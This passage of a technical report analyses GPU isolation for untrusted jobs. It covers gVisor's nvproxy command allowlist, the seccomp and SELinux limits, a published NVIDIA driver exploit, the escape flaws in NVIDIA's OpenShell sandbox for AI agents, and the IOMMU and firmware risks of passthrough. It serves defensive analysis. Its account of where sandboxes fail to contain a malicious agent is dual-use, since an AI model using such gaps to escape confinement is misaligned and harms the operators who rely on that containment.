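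There is little evidence about how long the wait usually lasts. Ecosyste.ms' *google/gvisor issues and pull requests*, from about early 2025, shows the developers proposing support for three drivers (535.230.02, 565.57.01 and 570.86.15) within about four days. They corrected the first driver's checksum on the day they added it, and the last driver appears in two changes two days apart, so the work can evidently be quick once it starts. The list does not show how long NVIDIA's drivers had been available before these proposals, or when operators received a gVisor release that supported them.

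GKE's sandbox for GPU jobs runs only on Container-Optimized OS, Google's operating system for container hosts. According to Google Cloud's *Container-Optimized OS Release Notes*, a development version added driver 580.105.08 on 10 December 2025 and made it the default for every type of GPU. On 21 May 2026, according to the same notes, another development version added the R595 branch and dropped the R535 drivers. NVIDIA had disclosed CVE-2026-24187, which affected both branches, two days earlier, but the notes do not connect the two events.

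Dropping a driver branch can cause trouble for operators outside Google. Once nvproxy follows GKE and drops R535, new gVisor releases will reject R535 drivers. Older releases will still work with the R535 versions they already support, but not with later security fixes on that branch. The operator then has to move to a newer branch, which may mean retesting every job.

GKE customers are in a better position because Google controls both the drivers and the sandbox. Other operators can use a gVisor command to list the drivers a given release supports, then compare that list with NVIDIA's bulletin before changing a host.

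Google's influence over gVisor may also lessen. In October 2026, gVisor's developers announced that the project was moving to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and changing its governance. The supported drivers may still follow GKE's.

### What a sandboxed job can use

The operator has to switch nvproxy on with a flag. Even then, gVisor exposes only part of NVIDIA's driver:

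| Part of the driver | Available by default | Available if the operator allows it | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device files | `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm` and one file for each card | None | `/dev/nvidia-caps/*`, `/dev/nvidia-drm`, `/dev/nvidia-modeset` |
| Driver capabilities | Compute and utility | Graphics and video | Any others |

A driver capability is a group of NVIDIA libraries and programs that serve one purpose. CUDA needs the compute capability, while programs that draw with the Vulkan graphics interface need the graphics capability. The files under `/dev/nvidia-caps` mainly control MIG, NVIDIA's system for partitioning a GPU. The other two withheld files are for displays.

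A container can request every capability, but gVisor grants only those the operator has allowed. The developers warn that each additional capability exposes more of the host's driver. The seccomp filter around the sentry also depends on these settings, so a compute-only sandbox can have a narrower filter than one that allows graphics.

Most of the reduction comes from the limited set of commands that nvproxy accepts on the device files. The choice of files accounts for little of it, because those in an ordinary GPU container lead to the same two kernel modules.

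gVisor's developers compiled that set by running many GPU programs and seeing which commands they needed. They keep it short to reduce the work of maintaining it across driver versions. This excludes a good deal of unused driver code, but a command earns its place by being common, and common commands can have flaws too.

A short list also causes some legitimate jobs to fail. In one gVisor bug report, a user's program on H100 cards issued a command that nvproxy did not recognise. A developer ran the program without trouble on an A100 in Google's cloud and suspected a difference in driver version or in the user's Oracle Cloud environment. The developer later found that the program could get stuck even without gVisor, so the unrecognised command may not have caused the failure.

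In the design proposal, the developers also considered withholding several of NVIDIA's background services, including the Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several processes run on a GPU at the same time. According to NVIDIA's documentation, MPS protects the processes' memory from one another but does not isolate errors, so one job's fault can affect the others. The developers were unsure whether sandboxed containers could use MPS safely.

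### Linux flaws that stay blocked

gVisor's developers say that nvproxy leaves most of the sandbox's protection in place, and give three examples of flaws that it still blocks. One is CVE-2022-0185, the Linux flaw in code that the sentry replaces with its own. A GPU job's ordinary system calls still go to the sentry, and the filter around the sentry gains only the NVIDIA commands on the permitted list.

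Another example, CVE-2023-33107, is a flaw in Qualcomm's graphics driver. A job in gVisor cannot exploit it because the sentry does not forward commands to that driver. By contrast, nvproxy deliberately forwards commands to NVIDIA's driver.

The remaining example is less convincing. The developers say gVisor's handling of ioctl calls blocks CVE-2024-21626, but that identifier refers to a flaw in runc, not the Linux kernel.

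Protection against Linux flaws matters for GPU jobs because much of their code doesn't use the GPU. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, noted that most models available online used Python's Pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when loaded. A malicious model could therefore take control of a job before the job did any GPU work. In gVisor, the attacker's code would still have to go through the sentry to open files, start programs or use the network. A known flaw in the Linux kernel probably wouldn't help, so the attacker would need one in NVIDIA's driver or in gVisor.

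### Driver flaws that pass through

gVisor's protection against flaws in NVIDIA's driver is much weaker. It blocks commands that nvproxy does not support, so a job cannot use them to exploit a flaw in the driver. But the developers acknowledge that if the flaw can be exploited through a command that nvproxy forwards, the host is vulnerable with or without gVisor.

Quarkslab's attack shows how hard it can be to tell which case applies. The first flaw it exploited arose when a job mapped memory from one part of the driver into unified memory. The 2023 proposal lists a command for this, `UVM_MAP_EXTERNAL_ALLOCATION`, among those that even a minimal CUDA program needs, so nvproxy can't refuse it. But the flaw also needed an unusual type of memory that belongs to no card, and none of the 13 object classes listed in the proposal matches it. nvproxy might therefore have blocked the attack by refusing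 to create that memory, unless the developers have since added the type.

gVisor may also make the later steps of an attack harder. Quarkslab used a webcam driver to put its own data in the freed memory, and a gVisor job has no access to that driver. More generally, a job in gVisor has fewer ways to influence how the host's kernel arranges its memory, because the sentry handles most of its system calls. An attacker who found a more powerful driver flaw might not need those steps.

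Nvproxy also does not check DMA buffers, the areas of memory that the GPU reads and writes directly. Jobs submit copy commands without an ioctl, so the addresses in them don't pass through nvproxy. A driver flaw that corrupted the GPU's page tables would be as dangerous under gVisor as in an ordinary container.

Even for commands that pass through it, nvproxy forwards some data without examining the contents, so in April 2026 an outside contributor, ibondarenko1, proposed in *nvproxy* to block that data. nvproxy is also not involved in setting up the container, so it could not have stopped the 2024 toolkit flaw.

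In 2023, gVisor's developers could not say how many of NVIDIA's disclosed flaws they could stop by checking parameters more strictly, because NVIDIA's descriptions gave too little information. Those descriptions are still brief, so an operator reading a new bulletin often can't tell whether gVisor blocks a particular flaw, and the safe assumption is that it does not.

### Jobs that share a card

The design proposal lists extra isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal. If two sandboxed jobs use the same card, gVisor relies on NVIDIA's driver and hardware to keep them apart. The developers left open the option of having nvproxy track every driver object a job creates and reject commands that refer to any others, if the driver's own check proved inadequate. The July 2024 code has the tables of clients and objects that this check would need, but managing pinned memory also requires tracking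 objects.

Google advises GKE customers not to use GPU time-sharing in sandboxed pods because the GPU "isn't fully isolated between ...". A pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together, and time-sharing lets several pods take turns on one GPU. Google also warns that gVisor does not block every NVIDIA driver flaw.

Giving each pod its own GPU removes the danger Google describes, but pods on the same machine still share the host's kernel driver. A customer with especially sensitive work would therefore need to run untrusted jobs on other machines.

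Of GKE's two sandbox types, only gVisor can run GPU jobs, because the other, small virtual machines called microVMs, does not support GPUs. On GKE, gVisor supports only CUDA workloads, although gVisor itself can also run graphics and video programs. Google lists cards such as the T4, L4, A100 and H100 as generally available in the sandbox, and the newer H200, B200 and GB200 as previews. The sandbox lacks some features for large clusters, including RDMA, which lets machines access one another's memory over a network. That could rule out gVisor for training runs that depend on fast communication between many machines.

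GKE's machines have another layer of protection because each is a virtual machine on Google's hardware. According to the design proposal, Google attaches GPUs to these machines in passthrough mode, so the NVIDIA driver runs inside the virtual machine. A job that escaped gVisor through the driver would first gain control of the customer's virtual machine, not Google's physical host. On a company's own servers, gVisor may run directly on the physical host, without that layer.

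### Effect on speed

gVisor's guide describes the overhead on GPU work as negligible but gives no measurements. Perot's argument for expecting a small effect is that uploading code to the card takes few system calls and most later communication goes through shared memory, where gVisor adds nothing. This fits the way CUDA submits work. It is still an argument about how the system should behave, and it applies best to jobs that spend most of their time on the card.

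Other parts of a machine-learning job may slow down more. Loading many small files, for example, requires repeated calls to the sentry. An open report in the gVisor project's 2025 list describes far longer training times with LightGBM, a machine-learning library that often runs on the CPU. One unresolved report is weak evidence of typical performance, but it is a reason to test the whole job, including data loading.

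Google's settings can also affect CPU work, because GKE turns off Hyper-Threading by default on machines with Intel processors. Hyper-Threading lets one processor core run two threads at once, and turning it off protects against attacks between threads. Customers can turn it on and rely on the protection gVisor gets from Linux's core scheduling. Downloading a large model may also use up the host's limit on memory mappings and crash the job, so gVisor's developers recommend raising the limit.

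### Who uses it

Modal, which rents out computing power for AI and data work, is the clearest example of a production user. gVisor's list of users cites Modal's security documentation, which states that its compute jobs run in gVisor. In August 2025, a commenter writing for the company on Hacker News said that Modal had used gVisor for more than two years and valued having a sandbox with GPU support that could run on virtual machines. Modal had also recently begun saving and restoring running containers along with their GPU state.

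Northflank, a platform for deploying software, uses gVisor for GPU jobs when the underlying machines do not allow nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). Many rented cloud servers do not allow it.

Other well-known gVisor users may not use nvproxy. OpenAI runs "some higher-risk tasks" in gVisor, such as executing code, but the list of users does not mention GPUs for these tasks. gVisor (2026) describes a very large deployment at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where AI agents practise fixing software, and does not mention GPU support either. Such agents often need a sandbox only to edit files and run tests, while the model that directs them runs on GPUs elsewhere. In that case, their operators can keep the NVIDIA driver out of the sandbox.

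## How tight can a list of permitted GPU calls be?

A list of permitted GPU calls can exclude device files, individual commands and types of driver object, but it rarely controls the values inside a permitted command. The list also tends to grow as users need new features. gVisor's list would probably have stopped the attack that Quarkslab published in 2025, because the attack depended on an unusual type of memory that the list left out.

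### From device files to parameter values

The simplest allowlist specifies which device files a container can open. A container without `/dev/nvidia-modeset` can't send commands to the display module. But a GPU job must open `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm` and the file for its card, and once it opens a file, it can send every command the driver accepts there.

A list of ioctl numbers is more precise. It works well on `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, where each operation has its own number. For example, registering an address space is number 25, and mapping memory from the main driver module is number 33. On `/dev/nvidiactl`, however, two ioctls give access to much of the driver. One creates objects and, according to gVisor's *nvidia_driver_proxy.md*, takes the object's class from a field in its parameters. The other carries NVIDIA's control commands, the second layer of numbered commands, whose numbers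 are also in the parameters. Even a minimal CUDA program needs both ioctls, so a list of ioctl numbers alone has to allow every class and control command.

nvproxy therefore also checks control commands and object classes against lists of their own. gVisor's *classes.go* (2023), in a version from July 2024, defines 37 object classes, six of them for different kinds of memory.

A list could also restrict the values in a command's parameters, such as sizes, addresses and object numbers. nvproxy does little of this, and gVisor's simplest handler for `/dev/nvidia-uvm` checks none of them. Stricter checks are hard to write because a value's safety often depends on what the driver has already done. An object number that is safe in one command may be dangerous in another, or after the job has freed the object.

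| What the list names | What can enforce it | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Device files | The container runtime | Every command on the permitted files |
| ioctl numbers | A seccomp filter, SELinux or nvproxy | Every object class and control command sent under a permitted number |
| Object classes and control commands | A program that copies the parameters first, such as nvproxy | Any values in the parameters |
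| Parameter values | The same program, if its developers know which values are safe | Harmful sequences of valid commands |

None of these lists covers the work that a job submits through the doorbell, since that involves no ioctl.

### Why a seccomp filter can't check the parameters

An ioctl call passes the kernel a file descriptor, a command number and, usually, the address of a block of parameters. A seccomp filter can check the command number against a list. It can also read the address, but not the parameters stored there, because filters may not follow pointers, as the Linux kernel documentation explains in *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*.

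This restriction prevents time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, the type behind the 2024 container attack. If a filter approved a block of parameters in the job's memory, another thread of the job could change the block before the driver read it.

A seccomp filter has to permit all the commands in NVIDIA's control ioctl or none, because NVIDIA puts the command number in memory, which the filter cannot read. By contrast, the kernel documentation mentions `socketcall`, an older call for network operations whose operation number is a direct argument, so a filter can permit some operations and refuse others.

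On Linux, a filter can pause a call and notify a supervising process, which can examine the parameters by reading the job's memory if it has enough privilege. According to the documentation, the supervisor must copy everything it needs before it decides. Even then, if it lets the original call continue, the driver will read the job's memory again, and the job may have changed it. A safe supervisor would have to send its own copy to the driver, as nvproxy does.

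gVisor's two layers of protection are therefore not equally precise. The sentry can refuse a particular control command or object class, but the seccomp filter around the sentry can refuse only ioctl numbers. gVisor's guide states that the filter blocks the calls needed to exploit a flaw in a feature that nvproxy doesn't support. That is true if the feature has its own ioctl. If the feature is a control command, only the sentry can refuse it, so an attacker who had taken over the sentry could send the command to the host's driver.

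### Would nvproxy have stopped Quarkslab's attack?

Quarkslab's attack began with a command that maps memory from `nvidia.ko` into the unified memory system. The driver crashed if the memory belonged to no card. A job in gVisor could cause this crash only if gVisor permitted both the mapping command and that type of memory.

nvproxy has to permit the mapping command, `UVM_MAP_EXTERNAL_ALLOCATION` in gVisor's source code, because ordinary CUDA programs need it.

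Quarkslab's attack used the memory class `NV01_MEMORY_DEVICELESS`, which is not among the 37 classes in the July 2024 file. nvproxy would have refused to create an object of this class, so the job would have had nothing dangerous to map. The list would very probably have stopped the attack as published.

It would also have removed a technique that made the attack more reliable. The attacker needed the kernel to release freed memory for reuse, and Quarkslab found that creating deviceless memory had this side effect. In gVisor, the attacker would have needed another way to trigger the release.

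The July 2024 list is older than driver version 570.86.15, which Quarkslab attacked and which gVisor began to support in early 2025. A later gVisor release could have added the missing class, perhaps because a legitimate program needed it. To be certain about a particular host, an operator would have to check its installed gVisor release.

The list gives much less protection against the second flaw in the attack, the pointer that the driver left behind after a crash. Quarkslab found the functions responsible in many parts of the driver, and opening `/dev/nvidia0` is enough to run them. Every GPU job has to open its card's file, so no allowlist can keep a job away from this code. An attacker who had found a permitted command that crashed the driver at a suitable moment could still have used the leftover pointer.

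The developers left out deviceless memory because the programs they tested apparently never used it, not because they knew it was dangerous. An allowlist can therefore block undiscovered flaws if they are in features that few jobs need.

Checking values might have stopped the attack even if nvproxy had permitted the class. nvproxy records the objects a job creates, so its developers could have added a rule against mapping deviceless memory in this way. But they would first have had to realise that the combination was dangerous, and by then NVIDIA could have fixed the driver.

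### Commands that nvproxy forwards unchecked

In April 2026, ibondarenko1 pointed out that two kinds of control command bypassed nvproxy's usual handling. By the contributor's count, nvproxy had typed handlers for 183 known control commands. A typed handler is written for the layout of a command's parameters. For the two exceptions, nvproxy accepted up to 1 MB of data from the job and forwarded it without interpreting its contents.

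One exception covered any command whose number had the bit set that marks a legacy interface to the GSP, the card's management processor. nvproxy therefore permitted a whole range of numbers rather than particular commands its developers had chosen. The other exception covered commands to objects of the class `NV2081_BINAPI`, which NVIDIA does not document. Flaws in the code that handles these commands would be especially hard for outsiders to find because the GSP's firmware is closed.

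ibondarenko1 proposed to refuse both kinds with a "not supported" error. The contributor argued that ordinary CUDA jobs should not need them and that the developers could later permit specific commands, with typed handlers, if a legitimate use appeared. The proposal also compared nvproxy unfavourably with gVisor's proxy for Google's TPU chips, which has typed handlers for every command and rejects any it doesn't recognise.

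ayushr2, a gVisor maintainer, replied the next day. The maintainer agreed with the aim and said the change would definitely reduce the part of the driver exposed to jobs, but was not sure that ordinary jobs would still work. NVIDIA's libraries had still used the `NV2081_BINAPI` commands in driver version 525. Most users of Google's Kubernetes service had since moved to version 580 or later, so the libraries might have stopped using them, but ayushr2 had not tested this. The maintainer also noted that nobody could write typed handlers for undocumented commands, and asked another developer, nixprime, for an opinion. The proposal was still open on 11 April 2026, with no decision.

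The contributor says typed handlers "validate" parameters, which somewhat overstates what they do. A typed handler limits how much data a job can send and makes sure that nvproxy translates any addresses or file numbers in it, but it does not necessarily check that the other values are sensible. Typed handlers still help, because an attacker can do much less with a fixed block of a few dozen bytes than with a megabyte of arbitrary data.

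A compromise would be to record which of these commands current NVIDIA libraries send and permit only those command numbers. nvproxy would still forward the contents of permitted commands unchecked, but it would block all other commands in the same range. This would require testing on each supported driver, because NVIDIA can change what its libraries send at any time.

### How the list grows

When nvproxy refuses a command that a legitimate job needs, someone usually asks the developers to add it. In July 2024, luiscape (2024), a gVisor contributor, reported that training across several GPUs with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, failed on some machines with A100 cards. PyTorch uses NVIDIA's NCCL library to move data between GPUs, and NCCL needed a command that nvproxy did not recognise.

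luiscape reproduced the fault with four processes, each using its own A100. Three of them tried to send five numbers to the fourth. The job stopped with an error message that suggested a crash in the program or a network problem, which would have misled most users. gVisor's debug log gave the real cause, an unknown command numbered 66. This was `UVM_UNMAP_EXTERNAL`, which removes a mapping from unified memory. With the command added, all three transfers succeeded, and gVisor's developers merged the change on 8 July, five days after luiscape proposed it.

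The addition was reasonable, because many customers have little use for a sandbox that cannot run multi-GPU training, and some would run their jobs without gVisor instead. But the new command was available to every GPU job in gVisor, including those that used only one card. Unless the developers put a feature behind a separate switch, adding it for one customer increases the exposure of all the others.

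Profiling tools are a harder case. They help developers find out why GPU code is slow by reading detailed measurements of the card's activity. If two containers share a card, one might use these measurements as a side channel, inferring secrets about the other's work from indirect signs such as timing or memory use.

luiscape (2026), in *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability*, proposed to support NVIDIA's Nsight profiling tools with a separate switch to limit this risk. An operator would have to name the profiling capability explicitly, because the existing `all` setting would not include it. The contributor cited *Rendered Insecure*, a research paper on GPU side channels, as the reason.

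One of the proposed commands carries a list of operations on the card's registers, the small storage locations that control the hardware or report its state. nvproxy would copy the list into the sentry, correct its address and forward it. As luiscape describes it, the handler does not check which registers the operations use. The new switch would limit who can send such a list, but NVIDIA's driver would have to block any dangerous operation in it.

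During the review, luiscape narrowed the proposal by removing access to an additional device file, `/dev/nvidia-uvm-tools`, after finding that the tools did not strictly need it. ayushr2 was largely satisfied with the rest, but one of gVisor's automated checks then failed because the proposal referred to a parameter structure that did not exist in NVIDIA's driver. The maintainer thought that the command took no parameters. The mistake shows how easy it is to misunderstand NVIDIA's interface, even with the driver's source code available. The proposal was still open in late April 2026.

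### Android's filter for phone GPUs

Android also restricts profiling commands, but does so in the kernel, without a proxy. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) describes work with Arm to limit the commands that apps can send to the driver for Mali GPUs, which are in billions of Android devices. Google argues that making flaws unreachable is effective and often faster than finding and fixing each one.

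Android applies these limits through SELinux. The Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering* documents a template, new in the second quarterly release of Android 16, that sorts a driver's ioctls into three groups:

- **Unprivileged:** commands that ordinary apps can use.
- **Restricted:** commands that are obsolete or meant for driver development, which Android blocks on production devices.
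- **Instrumentation:** profiling commands, which are available only from Android's command shell or to apps that their developers have marked as debuggable.

Each device has its own lists, because Google separates the general policy from the commands of a particular driver. Phone makers therefore have some of the same maintenance work as gVisor's developers. Their task is easier in one respect, because they choose the driver for each phone and can test the list with it before release.

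SELinux decides by ioctl number, so, like seccomp, it cannot distinguish between commands that share one. The method suits a driver that gives its profiling commands their own ioctl numbers. It would work less well for NVIDIA's driver, where many of the profiling commands in luiscape's proposal are control commands that share an ioctl number with commands every CUDA job needs. SELinux could not block these profiling commands without also blocking the commands those jobs need.

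NVIDIA could make this kind of filtering more useful by giving computing, profiling and legacy commands separate ioctl numbers or device files. Linux's existing tools could then tell these commands apart without a proxy that has to match each driver version. Android's example suggests this would be worthwhile, although phone apps use GPUs mainly for graphics and have different needs from training jobs.

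### What OpenShell's rules leave open

OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* stated that turning on GPU access does not relax any security control. "Passthrough" here means making the GPU available inside a container, not assigning it to a virtual machine with its own driver.

NVIDIA's argument is that the GPU option and the security policy are independent. The option only assigns hardware, while a separate file sets the policy, and OpenShell continues to enforce that policy in full. This may be true of the rules themselves, but adding a GPU still exposes the sandbox to a large driver that it could not reach before. None of the four protections NVIDIA lists is designed to control what a job sends to that driver:

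| Protection in OpenShell | What it restricts | Why the GPU driver remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock, a Linux security feature | Which files a process can use | A GPU job must be able to use the card's device files |
| Network proxy that refuses connections by default | Connections to other machines | GPU commands do not travel over the network |
| seccomp filter | System calls and their direct arguments | It cannot read the control command or object class inside an ioctl |
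| Unprivileged identity | Actions that need administrator rights | Quarkslab's attack started from an unprivileged process |

These protections can still stop a malicious agent from reading private files or sending data to an outside server, as long as the agent stays within the sandbox. But an attacker who takes over the host's kernel through the driver can switch all of them off, because the kernel enforces them or runs the processes that do.

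An OpenShell policy stays the same when a GPU is added. NVIDIA presents this as a strength, but it also means that the policy has no extra rules for the new danger. gVisor, by contrast, adjusts its filter to the GPU features that the operator has allowed. NVIDIA's explanation does not mention a list of permitted driver commands, so an operator should assume that a GPU job in OpenShell can attack the driver much as it could from an ordinary container.

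OpenShell has also had serious flaws unrelated to the GPU driver. On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 18 flaws in OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Two of the OpenShell flaws were rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

One of the two, CVE-2026-65093, let an attacker escape the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists all versions up to 0.0.33 as affected and classifies the fault as an uncontrolled search path, which means that a program looks for a file or library in a place an attacker can influence. NVIDIAScape, the 2025 attack on the container toolkit, also made a privileged program load an attacker's library, but it used an environment variable.

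The other, CVE-2026-65083, was in the interface that creates sandboxes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026), from Croatia's national computer security team, attributes it to "an incomplete list of disallowed inputs". This is the usual weakness of a list of what to refuse, because anything left off it gets through. An omission from an allowlist may cause a legitimate job to fail, but it doesn't help an attacker.

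A third flaw let an attacker get around OpenShell's rules for web requests. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) scores it 8.5 and describes it as a path traversal, in which an attacker writes a path that leads somewhere the rules should forbid. OpenShell's check failed even though it covered values as well as the type of request. A proxy that tried to check every value in a GPU command would face a similar problem, with parameters that are much less well documented than web addresses.

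## Does giving a whole GPU to a virtual machine solve the problem?

GPU passthrough removes most of the danger from NVIDIA's driver. The host gives a whole card to one virtual machine and the driver runs in the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits the driver controls only the guest. To reach the host or another customer, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor, a mistake in how the host isolates the card, or a way to tamper with the card. In November 2026 researchers used a hypervisor flaw to read 127 GB of a cloud provider's host memory. No comparable attack through an NVIDIA card in passthrough mode appears to be public.

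NVIDIA's vGPU software, which shares one card among several virtual machines, gives much weaker protection because part of it handles the guests' requests on the host.

### How a card moves from the host to the guest

Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs each Kubernetes pod in its own small virtual machine, documents the whole process. Its test job is the same addition of 50,000 numbers that gVisor's developers used:

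1. Management software on the host detaches the GPU from its usual driver and attaches it to `vfio-pci`, a generic driver. VFIO is the part of Linux that lets an ordinary program, such as a hypervisor, control a device directly.
2. Kubernetes assigns the card to a pod. Kata's runtime looks up the card's address on PCI Express (PCIe), the connection between the processor and its expansion cards.
3. The runtime starts QEMU, a program that provides a virtual machine's hardware, with the card already attached. The host's kernel sets the IOMMU so that the card can reach only this machine's memory.
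4. The guest's kernel boots. The first program in the guest finds the card, loads NVIDIA's kernel modules, creates device files such as `/dev/nvidia0` and writes a CDI specification.
5. An agent in the guest creates the container, adds the files listed in the specification and starts the job.

The memory addresses that the guest's driver gives the card are correct only inside the guest. For each DMA request, the IOMMU translates the address into a real location in the host's memory, or blocks the request if the address is outside the guest's memory. The host's kernel controls these translations, so the guest can't change them.

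The IOMMU does not protect the guest from its own card. ShadowCurse (2026), a contributor to Amazon's small hypervisor Firecracker, proposed a form of passthrough in which the guest has no IOMMU of its own. In this design, the card can reach all of the guest's memory, including the guest kernel's. A job that gained control of the card's page tables could therefore take over the guest, but not the host.

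NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* says the host must not have an NVIDIA driver installed, because the driver interferes with `vfio-pci`. NVIDIA's management software doesn't install the Container Toolkit on these hosts either. NVIDIA's reason for removing the driver is practical, but it also greatly improves security, because the host no longer has the privileged software that an ordinary GPU container can attack.

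Other arrangements keep the driver on the host. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* describes an early version of a tool that switches a card between NVIDIA's driver and `vfio-pci`, which works only if no process on the host has the card's device files open. The tool lets one server run both ordinary GPU containers and virtual machines. However, a hostile job in one of the containers could still attack the host's driver and, through it, every virtual machine on the server.

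### Two earlier flaws in this arrangement

The 2024 toolkit attack needed a crafted image and a privileged program that set up the container. In Kata's reference setup, the guest downloads the image and its agent sets up the container using CDI, so the flawed mounting code would not run.

If a guest did run the vulnerable toolkit in its older mode, the attack would mount the guest's root directory inside the container. In a Kata guest, that directory holds little more than the driver, the agent and a few tools. The attacker also couldn't use Docker's socket to gain full control, because the agent creates containers without Docker. On an ordinary rented virtual machine with Docker installed, the whole attack would work, but the attacker would control only that customer's machine.

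Passthrough similarly limits the damage from a driver flaw. CVE-2025-33219, the integer overflow in NVIDIA's January 2026 bulletin, affected the Linux driver in four branches from R535 to R590, according to eSecurity Planet. With passthrough, a job that exploited it would take over only the guest's kernel and any other containers in that guest. A failed attempt would also do less damage. Quarkslab's attack left the driver's locks held, which with passthrough would stop GPU work in one virtual machine instead of across the whole server.

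However, an attacker who controls the guest's kernel also has more direct control of the card. They can write to its registers, replace NVIDIA's driver, and send requests to the card's management processor that NVIDIA's driver would never send. Many cloud customers already have administrator rights in their virtual machines, so they don't need a driver flaw to do this. The provider therefore has to assume that a hostile guest can do anything to the card that software can do.

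Passthrough also makes driver updates less urgent for the host's owner, because an attacker can use a flaw in the guest's driver only against the guest. Kata builds NVIDIA's kernel modules into the guest's image, so an update requires a new image, and running virtual machines keep the old driver until they restart.

### Flaws in the hypervisor

Many clouds use KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers working inside a guest virtual machine read 127 GB of memory from a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. The flaw affects servers with AMD processors that allow nested virtualization. According to KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*, fixed kernels existed by 21 November, but Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix. Operators who could not update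 could prevent the attack by changing one setting.

The flaw does not involve GPUs, but it would also defeat the isolation of a GPU virtual machine. If the host held model weights in its memory, an attacker might have been able to read them without accessing the GPU. A customer who wants to run Kata inside a rented virtual machine normally needs nested virtualization, so a provider that allows this extra protection may expose its own hosts to flaws of this type.

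A GPU guest also has virtual disks, network cards and other devices, and the hypervisor processes the guest's requests to them. Cloud Hypervisor, which Fly.io used for its GPU machines, fixed a use-after-free flaw in its virtual disk code in version 52 (CVE-2026-45782). The same version fixed several bugs that let a guest crash the hypervisor, including one triggered by moving a device to an invalid memory address. Firecracker fixed a bug in its virtual random number generator that let a guest make the host allocate more memory than the guest had supplied. Most of these bugs would let an attacker disrupt a virtual machine or its host, but not take control.

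*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 25 commercial GPU cloud providers by the research company SemiAnalysis between April and July 2026. The testers broke out of both containers and virtual machines on shared servers, gained administrator rights and showed that they could attack neighbouring customers. They used only publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes, some of which had been public for more than three years.

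These results reflect poor maintenance more than a flaw in passthrough itself, since a provider that had installed its updates would have stopped many of the attacks. Nanos and colleagues still call it bad design to rely on virtual machines alone to separate customers on the same hardware, because one missed update can expose everyone. Their standard is stricter than Wiz's, which a virtual machine alone would meet. They add that the leading AI labs rent whole physical servers, which means no other customers share the hardware.

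### Mistakes in the IOMMU settings

ShadowCurse's proposal makes an IOMMU mandatory. Switching it on may not be enough, however, because some requests between devices can bypass it.

Linux sorts devices into IOMMU groups. ArchWiki, the Arch Linux documentation site, defines a group as the smallest set of devices that a host can pass to a virtual machine. Dividing a group between virtual machines would break the isolation between them. In ArchWiki's example, a GPU shares a group with its own audio controller, which is harmless because both go to the same guest. But some slots don't support isolation properly, so the hardware layout can limit which cards a host can give to different guests.

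Two cards on the same PCIe switch may also be able to send data directly to each other, bypassing the IOMMU. PCIe Access Control Services (ACS) can force this traffic through the IOMMU, and NVIDIA requires ACS on Kata hosts. Some AMD systems list the ACS setting under the unrelated heading of error reporting.

Another PCIe feature, Address Translation Services (ATS), lets a device look up translations in advance and then mark its requests as already translated. If the host trusts that mark, an attacker who controls the card might be able to reach memory outside the guest.

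*Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*, a July 2025 talk by the company's security director, covered PCIe threats and mitigations and the security evaluations that Fly.io had paid for (Braun, 2025). A published summary of the talk lists attacks between cards and the settings for ACS and ATS among the main concerns.

There appear to be no public reports of a GPU guest escaping from a commercial cloud through an IOMMU mistake. This is somewhat reassuring, but a provider that found such a mistake in its own settings would have little reason to publicise it.

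### What one customer could leave on the card

When a virtual machine shuts down, the host can give its GPU to another customer, who gets a new virtual machine with a fresh driver but the same physical card.

An attacker who changed the card's firmware, the software stored permanently on it, might keep control after the guest had gone. Stealthium's *GPUs, the next frontier for*, a 2026 talk by a GPU security company, calls this the "Forever Compromise" because it would survive a reboot or a new operating system. The talk names no case of this happening.

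There is better evidence for flaws in the firmware. Some of the driver flaws in NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin were in firmware, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). To make a permanent change, an attacker who exploited a flaw in running firmware would also have to get past whatever checks the card makes on its stored software. There seems to be no public demonstration of a lasting infection on an NVIDIA data-centre card.

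A graphics card can carry an option ROM, a small program that a computer runs while starting. Hiding this program from guests is a common setting that may limit the danger to the next guest. CloudRift, a company that rents out GPUs, always hides it. CloudRift's *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV* gives reliability as the reason, since the program can make a virtual machine hang or start very slowly. Hiding it also keeps a new guest from running option ROM code that an earlier customer might have altered, but it does not protect against tampering with the card's other firmware.

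A GPU's memory may still hold an earlier customer's model or prompts if nothing has erased it. On an ordinary host, NVIDIA's driver can control what a new job receives. With passthrough, a hostile guest can replace the driver and read the GPU's memory directly, so the provider has to make sure the memory has been erased before handing over the GPU.

Edera's *Why GPUs Are the Weak Link in AI Security* states that jobs often run one after another without strong guarantees that their data stays separate, but it cites no test or incident as support. No published experiment appears to show one customer recovering data that an earlier customer left on an NVIDIA card. A provider could check its own service by filling a card's memory with a known pattern, shutting down the virtual machine, and searching for the pattern from the next one given the card.

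### Links between GPUs in one server

Servers for training large models usually contain eight GPUs, joined by NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections and NVSwitch switches. Traffic over these links doesn't use PCIe, so the host's IOMMU doesn't check it. If the GPUs in a server are assigned to different customers, something else has to keep their traffic apart.

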